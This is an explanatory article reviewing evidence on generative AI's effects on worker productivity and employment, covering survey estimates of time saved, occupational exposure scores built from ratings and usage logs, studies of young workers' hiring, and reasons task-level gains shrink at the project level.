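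The rate also varies from wave to wave. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reported the worker survey's figure for May as 45.2%, nearly five points above the August figure. With a few thousand workers in each wave, chance alone would usually move the rate by two or three points at most, so the mix of people who answered may have changed too. The rate had also fallen in late 2024, from 33.3% to 31.0%, before rising again. Comparing only May and August would suggest that workers are giving up AI, but the August rate was still about seven points higher than in the first wave in 2024.

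### Time saved, by people's own account

In its household survey, the Census Bureau asked people who had used AI at work in the past week how many more hours they would have needed without it. A quarter said less than one hour, 31% said one to two, 15% said three to four and 15% said more than four. Another 10% said AI had saved no time, and 3% said it had made their work take longer. The average saving is about two hours a week per user, counting the middle of each range and six hours for people who saved more than four. Spread over all workers, including those who didn't use AI, the saving is roughly 2% of a 38-hour week.

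The worker survey measures nearly the same thing and gives a similar result. In August 2026, workers reported using generative AI for 5.3% of all working hours and saving the equivalent of 2.1%. If all the saved time came from work done with AI, that work would have taken 7.4% of hours without it, so AI cut the time by 28%. This is within the range Bengio and colleagues give for most workplace experiments. It is far below the 92% implied by Anthropic's transcripts, probably in part because workers count the time they spend correcting answers.

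The agreement between the two surveys doesn't show that the answers are right, because both ask people to imagine a hypothetical week. People can judge this badly. In METR's trial, developers thought they had worked faster with AI when they had been slower. Some people may also give the answer they think is expected. Allen notes that firms and employees may have played down their AI use soon after chatbots appeared, when companies were worried about security. Allen also notes that senior managers may now feel pressure to present AI as a way to become more efficient.

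### Speed and value in METR's survey

METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and they reported far larger gains. Respondents included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 48 founders and managers. The median respondent thought AI made their work three times as fast. The median estimate for the value of their work was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question.

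METR expects answers about speed to overstate the increase in useful work, because people also use AI for extra tasks of little value, such as building an interactive dashboard that a project hardly needs. The value of the work is closer to what an employer wants to know, but respondents find it harder to estimate.

METR tried to make the idea concrete by asking about value in three ways. It asked how many months people would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, how many copies of themselves, without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them, and what fraction of the value they could have delivered without AI. Someone who answers "two months" to the first question should answer "half" to the last, but the answers didn't match as well as METR had intended. Respondents also estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by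 2 in March 2026, and they expected it to do so by 2.5 in March 2027.

METR has several reasons for caution. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and it found others through its staff's contacts and social media, so AI enthusiasts may be overrepresented. Its own staff, who know about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also looked closely at seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could see public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

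The typical respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR regards the answers as weak evidence of a large gain. Respondents did not actually have to give up any money, and METR had a language model estimate their salaries.

It is also hard to say how much such surveys exaggerate in general. Surveys tend to find larger gains than experiments do, but most of the relevant experiments used AI from 2024 or earlier, while most of the surveys came later, when the tools were better. METR suggests asking managers or people who study productivity for a living, because their views may be less distorted than the workers' own.

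METR's respondents reported much larger gains than respondents to the national surveys. A twofold gain in value is like doing an extra week's work every week, whereas the average user in the Census survey saved about two hours. Half of METR's respondents regularly used the coding agent Claude Code, while most of the country's workers do no programming. Both results could be roughly right for the people who answered, but we can infer very little about the average office worker from METR's.

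### Danish surveys linked to payroll records

Official records can show whether the time workers say they save affects their pay or hours. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed about 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces in late 2023 and 2024, in 11 occupations that chatbots seemed likely to affect. They then linked the answers to records of earnings and hours.

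*AI saves about 3% of your hours* (Sumi, 2026) reports that AI saved workers about 2.8% of their hours. But Humlum and Vestergaard found no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in any of the occupations they studied, and their confidence intervals ruled out effects larger than 1%.

Humlum and Vestergaard used difference-in-differences, which compares how two groups change over time. Suppose, with invented figures, that the average pay of people who adopt chatbots rises from 400,000 to 416,000 kroner, while the pay of similar people who don't adopt them rises from 390,000 to 405,600. Adopters earn more in both years, but both groups' pay grows by 4%, so the estimated effect is zero. The method assumes that the two groups' pay would have grown equally without chatbots. If adopters were already on their way to faster promotions, the method would overstate chatbots' effect on pay.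 They also used differences in employers' policies on chatbots, which workers don't choose.

The March 2026 update, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, again found no effect on earnings or hours but ruled out only effects larger than 2%. This shows that workers did not receive the full value of a 2.8% time saving as higher pay, but the study could not detect a small raise. Sumi reports that only 3% to 7% of the productivity gain reached pay, which would amount to an increase of at most 0.2%.

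An average effect of zero might hide large effects on a few people, so *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* examined the groups where effects seemed most likely. A revised abstract reports no effects among heavy users, early adopters, people who reported large gains or people in early-career jobs.

The work itself did change. Employers added tasks such as checking AI output and building AI into their systems. Some adopters moved to better-paid occupations where chatbots were more useful, but there were too few of them to raise average earnings. Payroll records alone would not have shown most of these changes.

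The update came out in 2026 but covers only the two years after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. It therefore provides good evidence about chatbots up to late 2024 but little about the coding agents that spread afterwards. Effects by occupation in more recent data need separate study.

### Executives in four countries

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, conducted with central banks between November 2025 and January 2026. On average, 69% of firms used AI, but 89% of executives said it had not affected their firm's sales per employee over the previous three years, and more than 90% said the same about employment.

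When executives report "no effect", they may often mean no effect that they could notice. Sales per employee also depend on prices, demand and staff turnover, so executives would find a gain of half a percent almost impossible to detect. They used AI for only 1.5 hours a week on average, which gives them little first-hand experience of what it does for a programmer or a clerk.

They expect larger effects over the next three years, predicting that AI will raise productivity by 1.4% on average, increase output by 0.8% and cut employment by 0.7%. Roughly half of the productivity gain would come from having fewer employees rather than from producing more. American executives expect a larger productivity gain, of 2.25%. American employees, asked the same questions, expected AI to increase employment at their firms by 0.5%.

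Firms have become better at predicting whether they will use AI. In a US Bureau of Economic Analysis comparison reported by TechInformed, businesses in 2023 expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%. At the end of 2025, just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and about 21% were. A firm's use of a tool is still much easier to predict than the tool's effect on its sales.

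### What official statistics miss

Brookings' *Counting AI* points out that the Census Bureau's business survey was not designed to measure how intensively firms use AI, or how many of their workers and tasks it affects. The Bureau has begun to fill part of this gap with a supplement, described in its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), that asks about 15 business functions, such as marketing and finance, and about staff training and changes to how work is done.

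When a firm pays its staff to prepare data and build an AI system, national accounts, the statistics behind GDP, often record the money as a running cost, even though the system may be useful for years. Measured productivity can then fall while the firm is building the system, even if the investment is successful, and rise once the system works. Economists call this pattern a J-curve.

Price statistics can miss improvements too. If a software company adds a good AI assistant to its product without raising the price, customers get more for their money, but statisticians may record no increase in output. Official statistics also leave out most of the benefit people get from free chatbots, as well as harms such as new security risks and losses to writers and artists whose work developers used for training. The missing harms offset some of the missing benefits, so the net error could be smaller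 than the missing benefits alone.

As a quick remedy, Brookings proposes a Generative AI Intensity Index. AI companies already count the tokens (pieces of text) that their models process. They would convert these counts to a common unit and report anonymized totals by industry and region, under standards set by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The index would be much faster to produce than a survey and would distinguish heavy users from light ones.

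But tokens measure how much computing people use, and the same task can take very different amounts. An agent that tries ten approaches to a bug may use far more tokens than a chatbot that fixes it at once, so the index could rise even if no more bugs get fixed. The index would also miss models that firms run on their own computers. If a shop uses AI inside bookkeeping software, the AI company may see only the software maker as its customer and assign the use to the wrong industry.

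Brookings also proposes changes to official statistics that would take longer to make. Statisticians would record spending on AI chips and data centres separately, treat AI services as an input that firms buy, and adjust software prices for improvements in quality. They would also link data on AI use to payroll records, which would let US researchers do the kind of study Humlum and Vestergaard did in Denmark.

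For work at home, Brookings suggests adding questions about AI to the American Time Use Survey, in which people report how they spent a day. A respondent could say that planning the week's meals with a chatbot took ten minutes, but would again have to guess how long it would have taken without one.

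## Combining capability and usage to estimate effects on jobs

Surveys and usage logs show who uses AI and for what, but they can't show whether anyone lost a job or failed to find one because of AI. Employment statistics track employment but rarely record whether a worker uses AI. Economists connect the two kinds of data by occupation. They score each occupation's exposure to AI, then check whether employment has changed differently in occupations with high and low scores.

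The early scores for language models relied on judgements of what the models could do. Some newer ones add usage logs, which brings them closer to what happens at work but also makes them depend on who uses a particular company's product.

### Theoretical exposure

Theoretical exposure is the share of a job's tasks that a language model could speed up substantially, as judged by raters. In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Tyna Eloundou and three colleagues devised a scale for scoring the tasks listed in O\*NET. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, 0.5 if the model would need extra software to do so, such as tools for looking up information or processing images, and 0 if even that would not be enough. A job's exposure is the average of its task scores. A job whose tasks all score 0.5 therefore has an exposure of 50%, the same as a job in which half the tasks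 score 1 and half score 0.

People produced one version of the ratings, and OpenAI's GPT-4 produced another. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI*, report that Massenkoff and McCrory used the GPT-4 version. If so, the 94% for computer and mathematical jobs is based on a language model's ratings of what language models can do.

The scale also reflects the technology of early 2023. Raters had to imagine a model that could take in at most 2,000 words and knew no recent facts. Today's coding agents read whole projects and run the programs they write, so some tasks that scored 0 would probably score higher now. A high score doesn't mean that AI could replace the worker, because someone still has to spend time on a task even if AI halves the time it takes.

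Exposure scores roughly predict where people use AI. *AI Exposure vs. Realized AI Usage* (Adhikari, 2026) compared seven exposure scores with Claude usage in 586 occupations. The rank correlations were between 0.49 and 0.64, so occupations with higher scores usually had more use. But no score explained more than about 13% of the variation in the amount of use, because use was so uneven. The 10% of occupations with the highest scores accounted for about 45% of use. The comparison slightly understates how well the scores predict use, since it measures usage as an occupation's share of all conversations, which depends partly on how many people do that job. Bick and colleagues avoid that problem by surveying workers, and they also find that exposure explains some, but far from all, of the variation in adoption.

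### Adding use to the score

Massenkoff and McCrory's measure, observed exposure, counts only the feasible tasks that people bring to Claude for work. They calculate it in four steps:

1. Take the tasks with a feasibility rating of 0.5 or 1.
2. Count a task as covered if it appears often enough in work-related use of Claude. The usage data come from August and November 2025.
3. Give a covered task full weight if its use is fully automated and half weight if its use is augmentative.
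4. Average the results over the job, weighting each task by the share of working time it takes.

In short:

**observed exposure = sum over all tasks of (share of time × weight)**

The table applies this to an invented job with four tasks, assuming that a task with mixed use gets the average of the two weights.

| Task | Share of time | Feasible? | Use in the logs | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
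| A | 40% | Yes | Half automated, half augmentative | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| B | 30% | Yes | All augmentative | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| C | 20% | Yes | None seen | 0 | 0 |
| D | 10% | No | None counted | 0 | 0 |

The job's observed exposure is 0.45. Its theoretical exposure is 0.90, if all three feasible tasks have a rating of 1.

People use AI for tasks that take up 70% of the time in this job, out of a feasible 90%. Observed exposure is only half the capability score partly because it gives augmentative use half weight. That weighting accounts for 0.25 of the gap between the two scores, and Task C accounts for the other 0.20. Observed exposure would be 0.70 if augmentative use got full weight and 0.20 if it got none.

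The same caution applies to computer and mathematical jobs, where theoretical exposure is 94% and observed exposure is 33%. Part of that gap must come from the half weights, and part may be work that people do with ChatGPT or Copilot instead. But observed exposure can also overstate how widely AI is used, because a task that appears often enough in the logs counts as covered for the whole occupation, including people who have never used a chatbot.

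Massenkoff and McCrory acknowledge that every step involves a judgement, such as how much use is enough and how much less augmentation should count. They tried many alternatives and found that the ranking of jobs hardly changed, which supports using the measure to compare occupations, as they do. The 33% figure is less certain, because a different weight could raise or lower all the scores without changing their order.

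Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure, at 75%. Customer service representatives come second, and data entry keyers have 67%. Thirty percent of workers, including cooks, bartenders and lifeguards, are in jobs with no observed exposure because their tasks appeared too rarely to reach the threshold. Adhikari, by contrast, lists data entry keyers among the occupations with much less use than expected from their exposure. Adhikari used an earlier release of Claude data, from March 2025, and measured the volume of use, whereas Massenkoff and McCrory measured how much of the job that use covered.

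Massenkoff and McCrory report that 97% of Claude usage falls on tasks that the raters considered feasible, including 68% on tasks rated 1 and 29% on tasks rated 0.5. The raters therefore seldom ruled out something people now do with Claude. But this test is fairly easy to pass, because raters who called almost every task feasible would also pass it.

Massenkoff and McCrory also compared their exposure scores with the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' employment projections for 2024 to 2034. Projected growth was 0.6 percentage points lower for every ten-percentage-point increase in observed exposure, while theoretical exposure alone showed no such relationship. They note that the government's past forecasts got the direction right but were little more accurate than extending earlier trends.

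Neither measure accounts for how well the model does the work. In January 2026 Anthropic published a variant that weights each task by Claude's success rate and by the task's importance to the job. Claude still appeared capable of a large part of the work in some occupations, such as data entry keyers and database architects.

### What a score implies for employment

Even an accurate exposure score doesn't show whether employment in a job will rise or fall. In a model built by Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), the effect on employment depends on how exposure is spread across the job's tasks. Automatic switching took over nearly all of a telephone operator's work, and demand for operators collapsed. A tool that files expense reports for academic economists affects only a small part of their job. They can spend the freed time on research or teaching, which may make them more worth hiring.

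In this model, higher average exposure generally reduces demand for an occupation, but concentrating that exposure in a few tasks weakens or reverses the effect. Demand could therefore rise for one job and fall for another even if both have an observed exposure of 0.45. In the first job, AI might fully automate a single task that takes 45% of the time, freeing the worker to do more of the other tasks. In the second, AI might help a little with every task, leaving no part of the job that only a person can do.

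Massenkoff and McCrory mention another theory, by Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, in which employment might respond only once AI has reached every task in a job. Massenkoff and McCrory took a simpler approach and assumed that any effects would appear first in the jobs with the highest average exposure.

### Unemployment among exposed workers

Massenkoff and McCrory looked at unemployment because it captures harm most directly. An unemployed person wants work and hasn't found it, whereas a fall in job adverts for one role might not matter if a related role has more openings. The data come from the Current Population Survey, a monthly household survey that is used to calculate the US unemployment rate and records unemployed people's previous jobs.

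Since ChatGPT's release, unemployment has risen slightly more among the quarter of workers with the highest observed exposure than among the 30% with none, but the difference is too small to distinguish from zero. The result was similar with cutoffs for the exposed group anywhere from the top half to the top 5%, and with unemployment insurance claims instead of survey data.

The comparison could detect a difference of about one percentage point. If everyone in the most exposed tenth of the workforce lost their jobs, unemployment in the exposed quarter would rise from 3% to 43%. A doubling from 3% to 6%, like the rise in the national rate during the recession of 2007 to 2009, would also be detectable. But the comparison could miss an increase of 0.8 points in the exposed quarter, which would add about 0.2 points to national unemployment. It also can't detect an increase that affects both groups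 equally.

The two groups were also very different before ChatGPT existed. Exposed workers earned 47% more on average and were nearly four times as likely to have a graduate degree. Higher interest rates or the end of a hiring boom in technology could affect them differently from cooks and lifeguards, so attributing even a clear gap to AI would require further evidence.

The Budget Lab at Yale University took a broader approach, reasoning that the mix of occupations would change unusually fast if AI were restructuring the economy. By October 2025 it had found only unremarkable changes, according to Massenkoff and McCrory. This is good evidence against large early movements between occupations, but it would not show whether a company had stopped hiring new graduates while keeping the same number of programmers.

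A more recent paper, *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, November 2026), found that unemployment has risen more since late 2022 in occupations with greater exposure to AI, especially among young workers. Unemployed people in these occupations take longer to find a new job, but workers in them aren't losing their jobs faster than others. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier result, which used eight fewer months of data and a different kind of exposure score, and could not rule out a small effect.

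Two August papers by economists at the Richmond Fed help estimate how much of the national rise in unemployment might be related to AI exposure. In *Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates*, Borovičková and Macaluso (2026) found that job finding fell more among workers in highly exposed occupations. In their next paper, *Aggregate or Structural* (2026), they calculate that less exposed workers account for about half of the overall decline in job finding since mid-2023. More exposed workers account for the rest, but some of their difficulty would have arisen without AI, since less exposed workers also had trouble finding jobs.

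### Young workers and hiring

A slowdown in hiring can hurt people who never appear in unemployment figures for exposed occupations. Graduates looking for a first job have no previous occupation for the survey to record, and some go back to studying or stop looking. Massenkoff and McCrory therefore followed respondents aged 22 to 25 from month to month and counted how many started new jobs.

About 2% of them started a job in an unexposed occupation each month, a rate that stayed stable. The rate for the most exposed occupations fell by about half a percentage point after the two trends separated in 2024. Averaged over the whole period since ChatGPT's release, it was 14% lower than in 2022, a result that is only just statistically significant. Workers over 25 showed no such fall. (The chart of these rates originally had the two groups' labels reversed, and Anthropic corrected it on March 8,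 according to TechInformed.)

The 14% is not a count of people without work, because a young person who doesn't start an exposed job may have stayed in their existing job, found a different kind of work or returned to education. Surveys also measure job changes less reliably than whether someone has a job.

Payroll records avoid some of these problems. ADP, a payroll company, handles pay for one in six US workers, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update*. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used ADP's records to compare employment in more and less exposed occupations, relying mainly on the exposure ratings by Eloundou and colleagues. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the more exposed occupations fell 16% relative to the less exposed ones, after the researchers controlled for changes affecting each firm as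 a whole. Employment of experienced workers remained stable.

In an August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) report a gap of 19% in June 2026, up from 15% in July 2025 on the same measure. The earlier 16% figure was calculated differently, so it isn't directly comparable with the 19%. The researchers found no sign that AI was displacing workers across the economy as a whole.

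The 19% is how far young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations fell relative to the rest, not the share who lost their jobs. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the most exposed two fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the others. For every 100 jobs at the start, the exposed occupations ended with 89 and the others with 110, and 89 is 19% below 110. If the less exposed occupations hadn't grown, the gap would have been 11%. The decline came mainly from hiring fewer young people, since departures rose little. Base pay changed little, though the data leave out bonuses and shares.

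Employment changes also seem to depend on the type of work. Young workers' employment fell in occupations that depend on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, while experienced workers' employment grew in occupations that depend more on knowledge from practice. This fits the idea that language models are best at what people have written down. The declines were mostly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks.

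Researchers agree less about how young people are missing out on exposed jobs. The Dallas Fed reported in January 2026 that fewer of them were moving directly into these jobs from outside the workforce, and that layoffs and slow job finding among the unemployed explained little of the decline. Kaymak, using later data, points to slow job finding rather than layoffs.

The same pattern has appeared in France. *Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, October 2026) reports that since late 2022, permanent hires of young people have fallen more in occupations whose tasks generative AI can most easily do or assist with. But contract terminations have fallen too, and total employment at firms that report intensive AI use does not differ significantly from that at other firms. If hiring and departures both slow, a firm can stay the same size while newcomers find it much harder to get a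 job there.

There is not yet clear evidence that AI has affected employment among new graduates as a whole. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, examined US unemployment in June, July and August 2026, the months when graduates usually have the most trouble finding work. Unemployment among recent graduates did not rise significantly compared with older graduates or with young people without a degree. Adding people who wanted a job but weren't counted as unemployed made the rate almost two percentage points higher, but this broader rate did not rise significantly that summer either. The group includes nurses and teachers as well as programmers, so a serious problem in a few occupations might not show up in the average.

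### Did the decline start before ChatGPT?

Iscenko and Millet (2026) argue that the fall in hiring began before companies had the technology, which would suggest that AI did not cause it. Job adverts for the most exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April 2022 and fell sharply for the rest of the year, but ChatGPT did not come out until the end of November. When a company stops hiring, its staff numbers fall gradually as people leave, so employment could start to drop months later without any new cause. It would drop first among the youngest workers, because their numbers depend most on new hires.

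Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, finds an even longer trend. Gan scored all 19,265 O\*NET task statements by how much each task involves producing a first version of something, such as a draft, rather than judging whether it is right. White-collar occupations with more of this first-draft work have grown more slowly in every period Gan examined since 2012, with no break after 2022. Higher theoretical exposure was also associated with a larger slowdown in growth in 2022 to 2025 than during the pandemic, but Gan says the study's design can't establish that AI was responsible. Someone whose data start in 2022 could easily mistake an older trend away from first-draft work for an effect of AI.

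Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They say some differences appeared before generative AI was in wide use, and that the gap shrinks when they account for education. The gap is also larger in their ADP sample than in national surveys. After they improved their data processing, their estimates that adjust for each firm's overall hiring still have the same direction but depend more on the exact method. They present the figures as descriptive patterns and say they can't establish from the data alone how much of the gap AI caused.

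They also have evidence against some other explanations. The gap remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations, or control for remote work and exposure to interest-rate rises. By November 2022, exposed young workers were roughly back to their pre-pandemic position relative to other young people, so the later fall was more than a correction of the pandemic hiring boom.

The hiring freeze of 2022 explains the start of the decline well, but it explains less convincingly why the gap grew by four percentage points between mid-2025 and mid-2026, long after interest rates had peaked. A slow trend like Gan's could still account for some of that growth. AI probably contributed to the recent widening, but none of these studies can show how much.

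Government records add some support. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Tucker, from the US Census Bureau, which found broadly similar patterns by age and industry. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab describes its main result as a fall in early-career hiring in exposed industries immediately after ChatGPT's release, though after adjustment some of the trends may have begun earlier. An immediate fall gives slight reason to doubt that AI was the cause, because few companies could have reorganised their work around a chatbot within weeks.

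### Whose conversations the scores reflect

Scores based on usage logs have an additional problem, which Yin and Ogut examined in May 2026. A platform's conversations don't represent the workforce, so a score built from them mixes what AI can do in an occupation with how often that occupation's work appears on the platform. They measure the imbalance with a simple ratio:

**representation = share of conversations ÷ share of employment**

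A ratio of 1 means an occupation's share of conversations equals its share of jobs. For computer and mathematical work on Claude.ai, the ratio is 32.3 ÷ 3.4, or about 9.5. The table gives some of their other figures, with conversation data from February 2026, and the Claude.ai ratios calculated from them.

| Occupation group | US employment | Claude.ai conversations | Claude API records | Ratio for Claude.ai |
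|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 3.4% | 32.3% | 51.7% | 9.5 |
| Arts, design and media | 1.4% | 10.4% | 5.2% | 7.4 |
| Education and libraries | 5.8% | 13.5% | 3.1% | 2.3 |
| Office and administrative | 11.8% | 9.4% | 17.6% | 0.8 |
| Food preparation and serving | 8.8% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0.08 |

The imbalance matters because it is correlated with exposure. Computer work is heavily overrepresented in the logs, and raters also judge it highly exposed, so the error raises the scores of jobs already rated as highly exposed. The imbalance also changes over time. Between the first and fifth releases of Anthropic's data, 42% of occupations moved to a different quarter of the exposure ranking, while the company launched Claude Code and changed its prices.

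Yin and Ogut tested how much this affects research on jobs by repeating the same analysis with different usage data. Each time, they used the same 13.1 million US survey records from 2015 to 2024 to estimate how employment changed after 2022 in more exposed occupations. With Claude.ai conversation shares from December 2024, one standard deviation more exposure (a typical difference between occupations) was associated with employment that was 0.12 percentage points lower. With shares from February 2026, employment was 0.22 points lower.

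Yin and Ogut then rebuilt Massenkoff and McCrory's score separately from consumer data (Claude.ai) and business data (the API). The consumer version gave negative estimates in all three releases they could compare, and the business version gave positive ones. The company, the models and the method of classifying conversations were the same, so they attribute the difference to who uses each product. However, none of the positive estimates differed significantly from zero, which weakens the evidence from the change of sign. When they used plain conversation shares instead of the rebuilt score, the business data also gave clearly negative estimates.

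The differences are larger for the government's employment projections. Jobs with one standard deviation more exposure are projected to grow 1.50 points less over the decade when exposure is measured with Microsoft's Copilot data, but 1.74 points more when it is measured with OpenAI's ChatGPT data. When Yin and Ogut used workers' own reports of using AI instead of the logs, projected growth was 1.67 points higher. A researcher could therefore find that the government expects AI-exposed jobs to grow faster or slower, depending on which company's data they used.

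### Reweighting, and how far to trust it

Yin and Ogut propose a correction that divides each occupation's score by its representation ratio, so that the occupation's influence matches its share of the workforce.

| Change per standard deviation of exposure | Original | Reweighted | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment after 2022, Massenkoff and McCrory's score | −0.139 points | −0.010 points | 93% |
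| Employment after 2022, Copilot score | −0.191 points | −0.110 points | 42% |
| Projected growth 2024–2034, Massenkoff and McCrory's score | −0.70 points | −0.38 points | 45% |

After reweighting, the first estimate is indistinguishable from zero, while the Copilot estimate remains statistically significant. Yin and Ogut expected the Copilot estimate to change less because Copilot's mix of occupations is closer to the workforce's. Reweighting also changes which jobs rank among the most exposed, from statistical assistants, programmers and actuaries to customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers.

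The correction may go too far, however. Programmers are overrepresented partly because they use AI more, and Yin and Ogut's comparison with survey data shows that overrepresented occupations tend to report more AI use at work. If AI affects jobs by being used in them, reweighting removes some of the information a researcher needs. Massenkoff and McCrory's score also depends on a threshold. Once a task has enough use to count as covered, further conversations don't raise its coverage, so dividing the score by the full ratio is hard to justify. As a rough illustration, 33% for computer jobs divided by 9.5 is about 3.5%, which is implausibly low for occupations where AI use is so common. The correction also treats conversations about programming as if only programmers had them.

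Yin and Ogut use the reweighted figure as one end of a range, rather than as the true value. For Massenkoff and McCrory's score, the range is a decline in employment of between 0.01 and 0.14 points. Yin and Ogut have to assume, without being able to check, that the choice of tasks within each occupation distorts the score in the same direction as the mix of occupations does. Their estimates also don't isolate the effect of AI, because for six of their ten scores, employment in more and less exposed occupations was already following different trends before 2022.

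These objections concern the size of the correction. The main criticism still holds, because a fixed property of an occupation should not depend on which company supplies the data or in which month.

Part of the evidence on young workers has the same weakness. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Claude queries to separate occupations where AI automates work from those where it assists, so any finding based on that split could change with another company's data. The 19% gap doesn't have this problem because it relies on raters' scores, which don't depend on who uses a platform.

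### Why more conversations don't help

More conversations would reduce random error but not correct for who is missing, as with more tasks in METR's follow-up trial. Suppose a researcher uses Claude.ai conversations to estimate the share of the workforce that does computer work. The true share is 3.4%, but the estimate would be about 32%, give or take three percentage points with 1,000 conversations and 0.1 points with a million. The larger sample would only make the researcher more confident in the wrong answer. Data from a second platform would help only if the researcher also knew how each platform's users differ from the workforce.

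This could affect people who have never used a chatbot. Yin and Ogut simulated a $10 billion retraining fund distributed by exposure. When they weighted occupations by their presence on Claude, $3.87 billion went to occupations with above-median pay in which more than 60% of workers had degrees. Weighting by employment instead moved money towards middle-wage jobs. The Claude logs don't include office clerks whose employers block chatbots or those who have already lost their jobs to automated systems.

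Yin and Ogut still consider logs valuable for studying what active users do. Logs cover more tasks than any survey and are updated more often, and they can quickly show that people have begun to use AI for a task such as reviewing contracts. The researchers think logs reveal more about how AI assists the people who use it than about whether it replaces workers. They recommend that anyone who uses logs to study employment also report results weighted to the workforce, try data from several platforms, and distinguish between what AI can do, how many workers use it, and how much those workers use it.

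To remove the remaining error, researchers would need a representative survey that records how workers divide their time between tasks and how much of each task they do with AI, using the same O\*NET categories as the logs. No such survey exists yet, though the one by Bick and colleagues comes closest.

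## Why gains shrink between the task and the final outcome

Even a complete record of which tasks people do with AI would not show how much more they produce. Someone may draft a report in half the usual time but deliver it no earlier, because a colleague has to check the figures and the client is away until Thursday. Time saved on one task can be lost in several ways, and a better model would prevent only some of them.

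### Checking the output

The person responsible for a piece of work has to check the model's output, which uses up some of the time saved. Researchers have measured the savings for AI scribes, which listen to a medical consultation and draft the note for the doctor to correct. Microsoft advertised that its scribe, DAX Copilot, saved an average of five minutes per consultation, but the studies covered in *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* found much smaller savings. In a randomised trial of 238 physicians at the University of California, Los Angeles, DAX had no detectable effect on the time spent on notes, and a rival scribe, Nabla, cut it by 9.5%. Two non-randomised studies found savings of 46 seconds per patient for DAX and 57 seconds per note for a third product, Abridge.

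Microsoft's figure may include parts of the consultation that these studies did not time. But in the study that found the 46-second saving, doctors also spent more time on the records system after hours, so some of the work probably moved to the evening.

Suppose a doctor takes five minutes to write a note, or two minutes to read and correct one drafted by an AI scribe. If one draft in ten contains an error that takes another ten minutes to fix, the average is three minutes. Halving the error rate only reduces the average to two and a half minutes, because the doctor still has to read every draft to find the errors. A larger saving would require doctors to leave some drafts unread, which a hospital may not allow even if errors are rare.

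### Existing systems and local practice

Physicians in the UCLA trial used the scribes in only 30% to 34% of visits, and about 15% of the physicians given a scribe never used it. If all of Nabla's saving came from the visits in which doctors used it, it cut the time spent on those notes by roughly 30%. A hospital that buys the tool for everyone still saves only 9.5% of note time on average. The low usage rate covers the whole trial, so early difficulties alone don't explain it.

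A tool may also be used on patients and under rules unlike those its developers had in mind. Epic, which makes hospital record systems, sells a model that scores patients for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported that the model gives a patient with sepsis a higher score than one without it 76% to 83% of the time. Outside researchers checked 38,455 hospital stays and found that it did so 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At a typical alert setting, the model missed two thirds of sepsis cases.

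IBM publicised up to 96% agreement between its Watson for Oncology system and a panel of specialists on lung cancer, but a Korean study of colon cancer found 49%. The two figures aren't directly comparable because they cover different cancers, but part of the disagreement in Korea came from local treatment guidelines and insurance coverage rules. Watson for Oncology is not a language model, and today's chatbots have far more medical knowledge, but someone would still need to give them the local rules.

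### Who answers for a mistake

A better model does not change who is responsible for its mistakes. In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, though this included uses such as transcribing dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Narayanan and Kapoor point to malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation as reasons doctors won't simply hand such decisions to ChatGPT.

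Those figures are two years old, and some doctors may have avoided chatbots because the chatbots weren't good enough. But a hospital's lawyers may insist on a doctor's signature even when a model makes fewer mistakes than the doctor. The law also prevents some time savings that would have come from skipping checks that protect patients.

### Steps that AI does not speed up

Most work consists of several steps, and AI may speed up only one or two. The consulting firm Bain estimated that writing and testing code takes 25% to 35% of the time in software development, according to Dubach's *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved*. The rest goes to work such as finding out what the customer needs, reviewing code and attending meetings.

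Take a project that lasts 100 days, 30 of them spent coding. If AI makes the coding five times as fast, it takes six days and the project takes 76, so the project is only about 1.3 times as fast. Programmers call the general formula Amdahl's law:

**overall speedup = 1 / (1 − p + p / s)**

Here p is the share of the time that AI speeds up and s is how many times faster that part becomes.

| Change to the 100-day project | Days | Overall speedup |
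|---|---|---|
| Coding five times as fast | 76 | 1.3 |
| Coding takes no time at all | 70 | 1.4 |
| Coding five times as fast, but review and repairs take ten days longer | 86 | 1.2 |
| Coding five times as fast, everything else 1.5 times as fast | 53 | 1.9 |

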